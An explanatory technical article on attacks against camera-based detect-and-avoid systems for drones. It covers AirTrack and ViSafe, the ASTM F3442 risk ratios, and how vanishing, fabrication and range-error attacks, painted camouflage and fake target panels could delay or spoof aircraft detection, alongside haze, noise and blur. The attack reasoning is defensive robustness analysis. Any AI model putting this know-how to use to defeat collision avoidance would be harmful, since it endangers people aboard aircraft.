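# Adversarial and corruption attacks on camera-based detection of other aircraft for detect-and-avoid

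## How does a camera-based detect-and-avoid system find another aircraft, and what counts as an attack on it?

Detect-and-avoid (DAA) is an aircraft's ability to stay well clear of other air traffic and avoid colliding with it, without relying on a pilot's eyes. In clear weather, the pilot of a crewed aircraft avoids other traffic by looking out of the window, but an uncrewed aircraft flying beyond its operator's sight needs equipment to do this. The aircraft carrying the equipment is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must find is called the intruder.

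A detect-and-avoid system can find other aircraft by running neural networks on images from cameras mounted on its own aircraft. These networks can make errors when haze, blur or sensor noise degrades the images, or when someone alters the images or the scene in front of the camera in a way designed to cause errors. The effect on the flight depends on where the error enters the processing chain and how later stages handle it.

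### Why cameras

Larger aircraft already carry collision-avoidance equipment such as the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which depends on transponders, radio devices that reply with an aircraft's identity and altitude. Such systems cannot detect an aircraft that does not reply. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) lists rogue drones, balloons, light aircraft, and any aircraft whose transponder has stopped working as traffic these systems can miss. Aviation standards call such traffic non-cooperative.

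Radar can find non-cooperative traffic, but its size, weight and power draw often rule it out on a small drone. Cameras are light and cheap. The payload in *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) holds six cameras, a computer and a navigation unit, and weighs about 1.6 kg including its casing.

A single camera does not measure distance, so a network has to estimate the range from the image. The intruder may also be tiny in the image. In one of the AirTrack flight images, the box around it is less than 15 pixels wide in a frame 2,448 pixels across.

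### What the standard requires

The relevant performance standard for small uncrewed aircraft is ASTM International's F3442, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023). It applies to aircraft no more than 25 ft across that fly below 100 knots in low- and medium-risk airspace. It covers only the avoidance of crewed aircraft and does not require a particular type of sensor.

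Its main requirements are risk ratios. The first concerns the near mid-air collision (NMAC), an encounter in which two aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other:

RR = P(NMAC in an encounter, with the DAA system) / P(NMAC in an encounter, without it)

For intruders that broadcast their own position by radio (ADS-B Out), RR must not exceed 0.18. For non-cooperative intruders, and those with only a transponder, the limit is 0.30. So if 100 encounters with silent aircraft would have ended in an NMAC without the system, at most 30 may still do so with it. A parallel ratio for loss of well clear, when the two aircraft come within 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically, has limits of 0.40 and 0.50 respectively. Cameras are carried to find silent aircraft, so the looser limit in each pair is the one that matters for them.

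Papers on camera systems usually quote a different pair of numbers. Ghosh and colleagues, working from the 2020 edition, write that the standard requires a probability of track above 95% and a range error within 15% at a given intruder range, plus a cap on the error in angular rate. (A track is a series of detections linked across frames and treated as one object with a position and a motion.) However, the performance section of ASTM's 2020 text sets risk ratios, as the 2023 edition does, and the 2023 clauses on the detection function don't contain either percentage. They require the system's integrator to identify the range, precision and accuracy needed to meet the risk ratios, and then to demonstrate them. It seems safest to treat the two percentages as working targets for a sensor, which are useful for comparing systems but not enough to show that a camera meets F3442.

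ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), or F3442-25, has replaced the 2023 text. The size and speed limits are unchanged, but the scope now refers to a "proxy for mid-air collision" instead of NMAC safety targets. The numbers may well change again, since the first task of ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), a work item opened on 14 July 2025, is to refine the risk ratios.

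### AirTrack, stage by stage

AirTrack, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a convenient reference design because Ghosh and colleagues describe every stage of it. It takes two successive greyscale frames as input, each at the full resolution of 2,448 by 2,048 pixels. It keeps the full resolution because shrinking the frames, as many detectors do to save time, could erase an aircraft that covers only a few pixels.

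**Frame alignment.** The ownship's movement shifts the whole image between frames, which masks the small motion of a distant aircraft. The first network estimates this shift so that the system can cancel it. Clear sky has almost no texture for measuring the shift, so the network uses a crop of 2,048 by 1,280 pixels from the bottom centre of the frame, where most of the ground detail lies. It outputs a field of displacements with a confidence for each, and the system discards those with low confidence.

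**Full-frame detection.** The primary detector takes in the two aligned frames and produces five maps at one eighth of the image resolution, or 306 by 256 cells. The most important is a heatmap, in which each cell gives the network's confidence that an object's centre lies there. The other maps give the size of the bounding box, a fine correction to the centre's position, the object's displacement since the previous frame, and the logarithm of its distance. The system treats each peak in the heatmap as a candidate object and reads the object's size, displacement and distance from the same location in the other maps.

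Nearly every cell in a typical frame is empty, so a network that predicted no object in every cell would be right almost everywhere. Ghosh and colleagues use a focal loss to correct for this imbalance during training. At a cell that holds a centre, the penalty is proportional to −(1 − Ĥ)^α log Ĥ, where Ĥ is the predicted heatmap value and α is a constant. The penalty shrinks quickly once Ĥ is close to 1, so training concentrates on the objects the network still misses. They also make each training target at least three cells by three, because the target for a distant aircraft would otherwise cover only one cell.

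The system cuts out 512-by-512-pixel squares around the four strongest peaks and passes them to a second detector, which can be a heavier network because it has far fewer pixels to process.

**False-alarm rejection.** A small classifier then labels a crop around each remaining box as aircraft or not aircraft. Ghosh and colleagues trained it largely on the detectors' mistakes. Because the classifier filters their output, the detectors can run at a low confidence threshold, which catches more faint aircraft but also produces more false candidates. The classifier is also quick to retrain when a new location produces new kinds of false alarm.

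In offset tracking, the system uses each detection's predicted displacement to estimate where the object was in the previous frame. If an existing track's centre was close enough to that point, the detection joins that track. Otherwise it starts a new one. The more common method, comparing how much two boxes overlap, works badly for tiny objects because an error of a pixel or two can remove the overlap.

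**State estimation.** Finally, a Kalman filter, which smooths noisy measurements into a running estimate of position and motion, follows each track in image coordinates. This stage outputs the intruder's angular rate and the estimated time to closest point of approach (tCPA), which the system derives from how fast the bounding box is growing.

### How well it works

Ghosh and colleagues tested AirTrack on held-out sequences from the Airborne Object Tracking (AOT) dataset, a large collection of labelled flight video. They also tested it in two sets of flights. In the first, they mounted the hardware on a Cessna 182, which flew near airports among ordinary light-aircraft traffic. In the second, a drone and a Bell 407 helicopter started from opposite ends of a runway at different altitudes, flew towards each other and turned right.

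The best-known result, a probability of track above 95% out to 700 m, comes from the dataset, not from the flights. It is a recall figure, the fraction of labelled aircraft that the tracker found, sorted by range. Ghosh and colleagues say that the standard does not specify how to compute a probability of track and that recall is their interpretation. Their median range error was within 15% up to 1.5 km, although in the single flight sequence they plot, the range estimates get worse from about 1.2 km.

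Whether 700 m is enough depends on how fast the ownship flies and how quickly it can turn. Ghosh and colleagues compared this range with the minimum ranges from the 2020 standard for five kinds of drone. A 90-knot aircraft that turns at 21 degrees per second needs 666 m, which AirTrack meets. A 60-knot aircraft that turns at about 32 degrees per second needs 703 m, which they also count as met. The other three need between 963 and 1,222 m. An attack that delayed detection by only a hundred metres or so would put AirTrack below all five minimums.

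Over the combined dataset and flight material, at all ranges, AirTrack's recall was 0.46 and its precision (the share of detections that really are aircraft) was 0.99. The low recall is less concerning because much of the dataset consists of aircraft well beyond 700 m. A stricter test of usefulness is whether the system has tracked an intruder for at least three seconds before the intruder comes within 2,000 ft. AirTrack did so in 96% of encounters, compared with 89% and 94% for two existing trackers that the team also ran.

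The false-alarm classifier accounts for much of the precision, cutting false detections from 0.0111 to 0.0018 per image. At ten images a second, that is a drop from one every nine seconds to one in just under a minute. Recall fell slightly, from 0.478 to 0.463, because the classifier also rejected some real aircraft. Recall was much lower for aircraft below the horizon, seen against the ground (0.36), than for those above it (0.59).

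### ViSafe: from detection to avoidance

AirTrack detects and tracks other aircraft but does not steer to avoid them. ViSafe, from the same university, adds the avoidance manoeuvre, so it can be used to study how a detection error affects the separation between aircraft. Kapoor and colleagues run AirTrack at eight frames a second on video from two cameras, reduced to half its original width and height. They convert each detection into a range, an azimuth and an elevation relative to the ownship, and combine the results across cameras. They use a separate Kalman filter for range because the network's range estimates are much noisier than its angle estimates and had been degrading the angle estimates.

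A safety controller then checks the autopilot's intended command 50 times a second. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity that stays at or below zero while the aircraft are safely apart:

h = c + d_thresh^n − d^n − k·ḋ

Here d is the distance to the intruder, ḋ is its rate of change, d_thresh is the minimum separation, and c, n and k are tuned constants. The value of h rises as the intruder gets nearer or closes faster. At each step the controller looks for the command closest to the intended one that the aircraft can physically carry out and that keeps ḣ ≤ −λh, where λ is another constant. If the intended command already meets these conditions, the controller leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the ownship turns or changes speed only as much as needed to meet them.

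Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees separation only if perception is always accurate and never misses an aircraft. Every quantity describing the intruder in these formulas comes from the cameras. When there is no track, the barrier function is inactive and the ownship follows its original plan.

Testing covered 12,000 simulated encounters, with rendered images fed to the real onboard computer, followed by about 80 hours of flight tests at two sites. The baseline for comparison is a plan with no avoidance, which always violates the minimum separation.

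| Encounter | Closing speed | Violations in simulation, with ViSafe / without | Violations in flight, with ViSafe / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, multirotor | 72 km/h | 2,213 / 4,000 | 2 / 4 |
| Overtaking | 18 km/h | 1,759 / 4,000 | 1 / 4 |
| Crossing | 40 km/h | 2,099 / 4,000 | 1 / 4 |
| Head-on, fast fixed-wing drone | 144 km/h | not simulated | 0 / 2 |
| Head-on, multirotor, second site | 72 km/h | not simulated | 0 / 3 |
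| Top three rows, intruder above the horizon | | 605 / 6,000 | 0 / 6 |
| Top three rows, intruder below the horizon | | 5,466 / 6,000 | 4 / 6 |

In simulations without any attack, ViSafe roughly halved the violations overall. It prevented about nine in ten when the other aircraft appeared against the sky, but fewer than one in ten when it appeared against the ground. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the poor result against the ground mainly to the vision system failing to keep a consistent track while the background changes quickly. Some of the ten simulated weather and lighting conditions also raised the risk by causing detection and tracking failures.

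The flight results look better, but they come from very few encounters, and the team thinks the larger simulated sample caught more of the awkward cases. The intruders were also drones, whereas F3442 defines an intruder as a crewed aircraft. With ViSafe active, average closest distances in flight were between 39 and 72 m, well inside ASTM's 500 ft (152 m) horizontal limit for an NMAC, so the separation that Kapoor and colleagues enforced must have been much smaller than that limit. The tests therefore don't show compliance with the standard, but they do show a camera-only system avoiding an aircraft that closes at 144 km/h, with about 13 seconds between the range at which the team expected reliable detection and the collision point.

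ViSafe remains a research prototype. Kapoor and colleagues want to add temporal information to the detector to help it find aircraft below the horizon, and to make the controller ignore inputs unlike anything in its training data. ASTM (2026) lists an active guide to test methods and data collection for showing that DAA systems meet F3442.

### What counts as an attack

A corruption is a degradation, such as haze, sensor noise or motion blur, that nobody has optimised against a model. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the image or the scene that someone has optimised to make a model err. The two can look alike to a person, but the distinction matters because a network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern that an attacker has computed for it.

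In its simplest digital form, the attacker takes an image x with the correct answer y, and a detector f with a loss function L that is large when the detector is wrong. The attacker then looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The constraint is an L∞ bound, which caps the change to each pixel at ε but does not limit how many pixels change. Authors often write ε as a fraction of 255 grey levels. In the 8-bit greyscale images of the AOT dataset, ε = 4/255 would let the attacker make each pixel up to four levels lighter or darker, which a person would probably not notice.

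A patch is a perturbation confined to one region of the image or one surface in the scene, such as a printed panel on a fuselage. The attacker may change the pixels there by any amount, so a patch is usually visible. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern meant to work on many images. A pattern used in the air almost has to be close to universal, because the view changes from frame to frame and the attacker can't repaint the aircraft for each one.

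Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Common methods are to query the model repeatedly and observe its outputs, or to develop the attack on a substitute model, though it may not work on the original. AirTrack's architecture and training dataset are both public, so someone without its weights could still train a fairly close substitute.

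The following examples of an attack's effects are inferred from the systems' design, because neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Kapoor and colleagues attacked their own system.

A **vanishing attack** makes a real object go undetected. For example, a perturbation could push the heatmap value at the centre of an approaching helicopter below the detection threshold, which Ghosh and colleagues set at 0.5 in their evaluation. Without a detection, the system would have no track for the helicopter. In ViSafe, the barrier function would then stay inactive, and the ownship would fly on as planned.

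A **fabrication attack** creates a detection where there is no aircraft. For example, a pattern on a rooftop produces a heatmap peak that passes the false-alarm classifier, and the ownship turns to avoid an aircraft that does not exist. The turn is at least a nuisance, and it is dangerous if it leads towards real traffic. The 2023 edition of F3442 makes the same distinction by counting a false alarm in the risk ratios only if it leads to a hazardous manoeuvre that ends in a loss of well clear or a near miss.

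A **wrong position or size** is the least noticeable of these effects. The system detects a helicopter 500 m away but places it at 700 m, so it begins its manoeuvre late. AirTrack's distance output may be especially vulnerable because it is a logarithm, so a small error added to it multiplies the estimated range. If it is a natural logarithm, an error of 0.14 shifts the estimate by 15%, which is the whole working tolerance. ViSafe then computes the intruder's speed and heading partly from changes in range, so the error would affect those too.

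What an attacker can achieve also depends on which stage of the pipeline the perturbation reaches.

| AirTrack stage | What it works on | What an error there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frame alignment | Mostly the ground, in two successive frames | Misalign the frames and weaken detection across the whole image |
| Full-frame detector | The entire image | Lose the aircraft's peak, or add false peaks |
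| Crop detector | Squares around the four strongest peaks | Lose the aircraft, or misjudge its size or distance |
| False-alarm classifier | A small crop around each box | Reject a real aircraft, or accept a false one |
| Offset tracking | The detector's displacement output | Break one track into several, or attach a detection to the wrong track |
| Kalman filter | The sequence of positions and boxes | Pass a wrong position or size on to the angular rate and tCPA |

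The tracker and the Kalman filter don't process pixels, so an attacker can reach them only through the detector's outputs. A perturbation confined to the sky will hardly affect frame alignment, which relies mostly on the visible ground. One on the ground might disrupt alignment, which could then affect the detection of an aircraft elsewhere in the image. Because the system is limited to four crops, four false peaks stronger than the real one could also keep the aircraft from reaching the crop detector, unless it lay inside one of their crops.

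An attacker can hide a real aircraft by making any one stage drop it, whether that is a detector or the false-alarm classifier, but a fabricated aircraft has to pass every stage. The classifier therefore protects against fabrication but adds another stage at which a real aircraft can be lost. Even without an attacker, it discards some real aircraft, which causes the small fall in recall.

Under the 2023 edition of F3442, a manufacturer has to test ordinary image corruptions or declare them as limitations, but the standard has no such requirement for deliberate perturbations of the scene. A detection function must meet its performance requirements in the presence of interference, noise and clutter, and ASTM's examples for cameras include direct sunlight, low contrast against the background, clouds, birds and moving trees. The risk ratios are averages over encounters that represent normal traffic,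 and a scene chosen by an attacker is not representative. The limits on hazardously misleading information apply to undetected hardware and software faults, and a network can misread a painted pattern without having such a fault. The security clauses restrict access to the system and changes to its software, hardware and configuration. They require the system's architecture to prevent break-ins such as tampering with the image stream on board, but putting a pattern on another aircraft, or on a roof below the flight path, requires no access or change to the system.

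## How many pixels does a distant aircraft fill, and what does that leave an attacker?

An attacker who paints a pattern on an aircraft can change only the pixels that the aircraft covers in another aircraft's camera. The number of these pixels, called the intruder's pixel footprint, depends on the aircraft's size, its range and the camera's optics, so a short calculation gives a rough value for any encounter. The AOT dataset, which AirTrack was trained on, contains examples of real footprints.

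### The AOT dataset

Amazon's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset* contains 4,943 flight sequences of about 120 seconds each, at ten frames a second. Its more than 5.9 million frames are 8-bit greyscale images of 2,448 by 2,048 pixels. About 3.3 million frames show no airborne object, and the rest average 1.3 labelled objects each.

According to AIcrowd, which hosted a 2021 competition on the dataset, two aircraft with cameras and GPS receivers flew planned encounters, closing at up to 70 m/s, and their GPS positions gave the range between them. People then labelled every visible airborne object by hand, including unplanned ones such as birds and passing light aircraft. Only the planned aircraft have a known range, and AIcrowd lists only two of them, a helicopter and an aeroplane. A curve of detection against range, such as the one behind AirTrack's 700 m result, is therefore based on much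 less varied data than the size of the dataset suggests.

The middle half of the ranges lies between about 600 and 2,000 m. All the footage is from daytime. About 80% of the targets are above the horizon, and visibility is poor in only 5% of the sequences.

The labelled areas range from 4 to 1,000 square pixels. The average is about 0.01% of the image, or roughly 500 square pixels, the area of a square 22 pixels wide. Even the largest is slightly under 32 by 32 pixels, the size below which the widely used COCO benchmark calls an object small. Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Close-Proximity Safe and Seamless Operation of Manned and Unmanned Aircraft*, point out that standard detectors have low precision and recall below that size.

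These areas only approximate the aircraft's silhouettes. The annotators could not draw tight outlines around objects this small, so they used circles with a radius of 3 pixels for tiny objects and 8 pixels for small ones. In AIcrowd's sample annotation, an aeroplane 1,366 m away has a box of 6 by 6 pixels, which matches the diameter of the smaller circle.

The competition's scoring also allowed for imprecise boxes by enlarging very small ones to a minimum area before measuring the overlap between predicted and labelled boxes. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but it means an attack that moved a box by a pixel or two might not lower the score.

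### From metres to pixels

For an object near the centre of the view, the footprint follows from similar triangles:

width in pixels = f × S / R

Here S is the object's width in metres, R is its range in metres, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The object's area in pixels is proportional to the square of f/R, so doubling the range cuts the area to a quarter. The area also depends on the shape the aircraft presents. Andrews (1984), who modelled how pilots spot other traffic, calculates the visible area from the type of aircraft and the angle from which it is seen, then combines it with range to get the solid angle the target fills.

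AirTrack has six cameras that together cover about 220° horizontally and 48° vertically. If the cameras are level, 48° across 2,048 pixels gives a focal length of f = 1,024 / tan 24°, or about 2,300 pixels. This is a better estimate than the roughly 3,700 pixels from dividing 220° equally among the six cameras, which assumes that their views do not overlap.

ViSafe's published detection range, for a similar six-camera payload, gives almost the same answer. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that AirTrack reliably detects an aircraft when its frontal diagonal spans at least 14 pixels, which it does out to a distance of 163.2 times the diagonal's length. Multiplying the two numbers gives f ≈ 2,285 pixels. Each camera therefore sees about 56° horizontally, and neighbouring views overlap heavily.

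The table uses f = 2,285. The last column is explained below.

| Range | One pixel covers | 11 m wingspan | 4.27 m helicopter diagonal | 1 m cabin width | Shortest stripe cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.13 m | 84 px | 33 px | 7.6 px | 0.26 m |
| 700 m | 0.31 m | 36 px | 14 px | 3.3 px | 0.61 m |
| 2,000 m | 0.88 m | 13 px | 4.9 px | 1.1 px | 1.75 m |

The camera behind the AOT footage is slightly coarser, averaging 0.48 milliradians per pixel, so one pixel covers 0.34 m at 700 m and 0.96 m at 2 km. ViSafe's network takes half-size images, so an aircraft spans half as many pixels as the table lists. If the 14-pixel minimum refers to the full-size image, as the focal length implies, the network receives only about seven pixels.

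An aircraft with a wingspan of 36 pixels has little room for a painted pattern when seen from the front. At 700 m, a wing 0.2 m thick is only two-thirds of a pixel high, and much of the box around the aircraft is sky. The main surface left is the front of the cabin, which is about three pixels wide.

An aircraft fills more pixels when seen from the side. *Predicting Visibility of Aircraft* (Watson, Ramirez and Salud, 2009) lists a Cessna 172 as 8.21 m long and 2.68 m high, so its side view would fit in a box of about 27 by 9 pixels at 700 m and about 9 by 3 pixels at 2 km.

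*Sense and Avoid for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Dolph, Logan and colleagues, 2017) describes NASA flights in which a small aircraft filmed other small aircraft, including a 21%-scale model of a Cirrus SR22. For most of the time that it was visible, the model was a shapeless speck, in one example about 5 by 5 pixels. While it banked about 300 m away, it covered about 14 by 14 pixels and had a recognisable shape. A full-size SR22 would appear the same size to that camera at about 1.4 km.

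Dolph and colleagues also tried SURF, a hand-designed method that recognises an object by matching several distinctive points on it. They had previously used it to find a crewed aircraft with a reference image of 80 by 85 pixels. It failed on the scale model, which appeared as a speck and typically yielded only one such point. This failure shows, in real air-to-air footage, that an aircraft of this size has hardly any internal detail for a pattern to alter. It is weak evidence about AirTrack's accuracy, because SURF is not a neural network.

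A small image can still carry some information about what the object is. *AVID* (Raghavan, Rao and Selvi, 2026) studied birds and drones filmed from the ground, 68% of which measured 8 to 16 pixels on a side. For targets of 12 to 16 pixels in visible light, it gives an upper bound of 0.148 on the error of the best possible bird-or-drone classifier, assuming a fixed set of image features and a fitted statistical model. This suggests that a classifier such as AirTrack's false-alarm filter may find useful information even where a person sees only a blob, although the bound does not measure a detector's accuracy and the cameras were on the ground.

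### What survives of a painted pattern

A camera needs at least two pixels for each cycle of a striped pattern, one for the light stripe and one for the dark. The shortest cycle that it can record is therefore

2 × R / f

which is 0.61 m at 700 m and 1.75 m at 2 km. A cabin 1 m wide has room for about one and a half cycles at 700 m. At 2 km it has no room for even one, and the attacker can control little more than its overall brightness. Colour doesn't help either, because AirTrack works on greyscale images.

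Finer stripes mostly average out to grey. Some may show up as false, coarser stripes (aliasing), but the result changes with small shifts in range and position, so an attacker could hardly rely on it. Even stripes at exactly two pixels per cycle can vanish if each pixel covers half a light stripe and half a dark one.

Watson and colleagues describe an older engineering approach that rates an imaging system by the number of visible "cycles on target". Engineers convert this number into a probability of success, with a separate calibration for each task, such as detecting a vehicle or identifying its type. The number also helps show what an attacker can do, because a pattern that depends on fine texture cannot work when only one cycle fits on the target.

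Blur reduces contrast further, because each pixel averages the light that falls on it and no lens focuses a point perfectly. Suppose the lens spreads each point into a bell-shaped spot with a standard deviation of half a pixel. For smoothly varying stripes at two pixels per cycle, the averaging leaves at most 64% of the contrast and the lens leaves 29% of that, or about 19% overall. At four pixels per cycle, about 66% remains. These percentages depend heavily on the assumed blur, but any reasonable amount of blur removes much more contrast from fine detail than from coarse shapes.

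Haze weakens everything on the aircraft, fine or coarse. Under Koschmieder's law, an object's contrast with the sky at the horizon falls exponentially with range:

C(R) = C₀ × exp(−βR)

C₀ is the contrast at close range, and β measures how strongly the air scatters and absorbs light. If visibility V is the distance at which a black object's contrast falls to 5%, then β is about 3/V. With 10 km visibility, 81% of the contrast remains at 700 m and 55% at 2 km. With 5 km visibility, 66% remains at 700 m and 30% at 2 km.

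These losses multiply. If a pattern's light and dark stripes differ by 100 grey levels up close, then at 700 m, with 10 km visibility and the blur assumed above, they would differ by only about 15 levels at two pixels per cycle. At four pixels per cycle they would differ by about 54, but each cycle would have to be 1.2 m long, which is wider than the cabin. The pattern also has to keep working as the aircraft approaches. It covers about eight times as many pixels at 700 m as at 2 km, and details that were invisible at first begin to appear.

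### The attacker's budget

A toy model helps to compare a strong change to a few pixels with a faint change to many. Suppose that the detector's score for an aircraft at a particular place is a weighted sum of pixel values:

s = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The attacker can change each pixel in some set A by at most ε grey levels. The largest possible change in the score is then

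|Δs| ≤ ε × Σ |wᵢ|, summed over the pixels in A

To lower the score by this amount, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by ε. To raise the score, the attacker does the opposite.

If all the weights are equally large, the effect depends only on the number of pixels changed multiplied by the size of the change. Changing 100 pixels by 100 grey levels therefore has the same effect as changing 1,250 pixels by 8 levels, since both products are 10,000. The first change is like repainting a small panel in strong contrast, while the second is a barely visible perturbation over a square about 35 pixels wide, or 0.025% of the frame.

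In this model, an optimised perturbation also does more damage than random noise of the same strength, because its changes all push the score in the same direction. Their effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, N. Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of N. This means an attacker gains less from optimisation on a small surface. The optimised perturbation has about 35 times the effect of random noise over 1,250 pixels, but only about four times the effect over the 16 or so pixels that the front of a cabin might cover at 700 m.

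A real detector differs from this model in ways that could help or hurt the attacker:

- The weights are not equal. Pixels on the aircraft and around its edges probably matter much more than sky a hundred pixels away, so the 1,250 faint changes may be worth far less than the arithmetic suggests.
- A neural network is not linear. The effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, and a small change can set off a large one in later layers.
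- Pixel values stop at 0 and 255. An attacker cannot brighten a patch of sky that is already white.
- The lens links neighbouring pixels. A digital attacker can make one pixel lighter and the next one darker, but blur largely removes such a pattern when it is painted on a surface.
- AirTrack compares two frames and runs more than one network, so a change that works on one frame or one stage may not work on the next.

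The toy model also treats a light aircraft on a darker background as the opposite of a dark aircraft on a lighter one, but a trained detector should recognise both. An attacker who paints over a dark aircraft to match the sky could therefore make it visible again by painting it too light.

### Why a small footprint cuts both ways

With equal weights, the aircraft's contribution to the score is its number of pixels multiplied by its contrast. According to Watson and colleagues, Andrews's model of human pilots similarly assumed that an aircraft's detectability was proportional to its solid angle multiplied by its contrast, and the model fitted the flight data well. That result concerns human eyes, but it makes the product a reasonable first guess at how much signal a distant aircraft provides.

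In this example, a helicopter at 700 m covers 100 pixels, about the area of a square with a 14-pixel diagonal, and differs from the sky by 40 grey levels. With every weight set to 1, its signal is 4,000. The example assumes that the detector reports an aircraft when the signal reaches 2,000. The table shows how much an attacker would have to change to hide the helicopter, ignoring haze.

| Range | Pixels on the helicopter | Signal | Reduction needed | If spread over the helicopter only | If limited to 8 levels per pixel |
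|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 m | 400 | 16,000 | 14,000 | 35 levels | 1,750 px |
| 700 m | 100 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 20 levels | 250 px |
| 900 m | 60 | 2,420 | 420 | 7 levels | 52 px |

An attacker who can paint only the helicopter has fewer pixels to work with at long range, but the signal shrinks at the same rate, so the smaller surface is not in itself a handicap. Near the limit of detection, the helicopter's signal is barely above the detection threshold, so a modest loss of contrast is enough to hide it. At close range, the attacker would have to remove nearly all the contrast.

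An attacker who can alter the digital image gains more from distance, because the aircraft's signal shrinks with range but the number of background pixels available for faint changes does not. At 700 m, the 250 pixels needed are already more than the helicopter covers, so this attacker must also change pixels in the surrounding sky. Only an experiment can show whether those sky pixels influence a real detector enough for the attack to work.

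Painting an aircraft would probably delay its detection rather than prevent it. In the toy model, the maximum detection range is proportional to the square root of the contrast, so a 27% reduction in contrast cuts the range from 700 m to 600 m. A range of 600 m is already too short for any of the drones that Ghosh and colleagues considered. A coat of paint closer to the brightness of the sky could achieve this without an intricate pattern, which makes the attack hard to distinguish from ordinary camouflage.

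A small footprint also makes an aircraft easier to fake. In the toy model, 50 pixels that differ from a plain background by 40 levels are enough to reach the threshold, and they fit in a square about seven pixels wide. The object can be smaller than an aircraft if it is closer, because the footprint depends only on the ratio of size to range. A square panel 0.9 m wide at 300 m covers the same number of pixels as one 2.1 m wide at 700 m. A detector has few clues to tell them apart in a single image, although their motion over several frames may differ.

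Natural objects already cause false detections. Dolph and colleagues built a tracker that detected small features moving between frames, and its false detections above the horizon included the tip of a cloud. The team thought a human pilot would also have needed a second look at some of these shapes. AIcrowd's competition allowed few such mistakes, ranking a tracking system only if it averaged no more than one false alarm every two hours of flight.

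## How much do haze, noise and blur degrade detection when nobody is attacking?

Haze and blur weaken the signal from a distant aircraft much as camouflage paint does, and sensor noise makes the remaining signal harder to detect. An attacker who can choose the conditions may therefore not need to add a perturbation.

### What each corruption does to a few pixels

Blur spreads an aircraft's contrast over more pixels. Suppose an aircraft five pixels wide differs from the sky by 40 grey levels, and the image shifts sideways by ten pixels while the shutter is open. Each pixel then records the aircraft for at most half the exposure, so the difference drops to at most 20 levels along a streak 15 pixels long. An aircraft 50 pixels wide would lose contrast only near its edges.

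Small drones turn fast enough for motion blur to matter. One of the drones that Ghosh and colleagues considered turns at 21 degrees per second, which would shift the view from a camera like AirTrack's by about four pixels during a 5-millisecond exposure.

Noise competes with the contrast. For a detector that adds up exactly the right pixels, the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = C × √N / σ

where C is the aircraft's contrast in grey levels, N is the number of pixels it covers and σ is the typical size of the random error in each pixel. Take the helicopter from the toy model, which covers 100 pixels at 700 m with a contrast of 40 levels, and assume heavy noise with σ = 20. The ratio is 20 at 700 m. At 2 km, where the helicopter covers only 12 pixels, it is 7, which is still comfortable.

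Haze reduces the helicopter's contrast with its background. By Koschmieder's law, 30% of the contrast remains at 2 km when visibility is 5 km, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about 2. This is too low for a system that searches the whole frame. AirTrack's heatmap has about 78,000 cells, and if each held independent noise, well over a thousand would exceed that level by chance in every frame. The detector would need a higher threshold to avoid these false detections, and would then miss the helicopter.

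Haze without noise is less harmful, because a network can learn to respond to weaker contrast. But the network can't recover contrast that noise has hidden, or that the camera has rounded away because it was less than one grey level.

### The air-to-air benchmark

Researchers usually measure these losses by using software to add corruptions to clean, labelled images. The objects stay where they were, so the labels remain valid, and researchers can test the same scene at several levels of corruption. *Benchmarking robustness in object detection* (2019) applied this method to everyday photographs and road scenes, where corruption reduced standard detectors to as little as 30–60% of their original performance.

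AOT-C (2024) was the first benchmark of corrupted images for air-to-air detection. It applies seven types of corruption to images from the AOT dataset, based on real flight conditions, including bad weather and camera hardware faults. Of the eight object detectors tested at increasing levels of corruption, those from the YOLO family, which find and classify objects in a single pass, degraded least. Transformer-based detectors degraded much more, as did Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Fog caused only a mild loss. Further training on corrupted images improved detection in real flights.

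AOT-C is the most direct evidence available on ordinary corruption because its images show real aircraft filmed from other aircraft. However, it scores only object detectors, and the other stages of a complete detect-and-avoid system such as AirTrack might reduce or add to the loss in detection performance.

Studies of other kinds of imagery also find that training on corrupted images helps, but their results differ from AOT-C's on the effect of fog and on how much detector type matters.

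### Fog in graded steps

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports a much steeper loss in fog. The researchers added synthetic fog to video of drones filmed from the ground, at ten strengths set by a scattering coefficient β. They trained one copy of the single-pass detector YOLOv5m on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones.

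The table gives mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed objects and false detections. This version averages over several thresholds for how much a predicted box must overlap the labelled one.

| Fog strength β | mAP, trained on clear images | mAP, trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
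| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The detector trained on clear images lost a third of its score in even the lightest fog. Training on foggy images recovered most of the loss in light and moderate fog. However, it lowered the score in clear air by 9%, and the score still collapsed in the thickest fog.

Most of the damage came from missed drones. At β = 0.07, the clear-trained detector's recall had fallen from 0.919 to 0.382. The remaining correct boxes were still well placed, with an average overlap of about 0.75 at every fog level. In this test, fog therefore had much the same effect as a vanishing attack.

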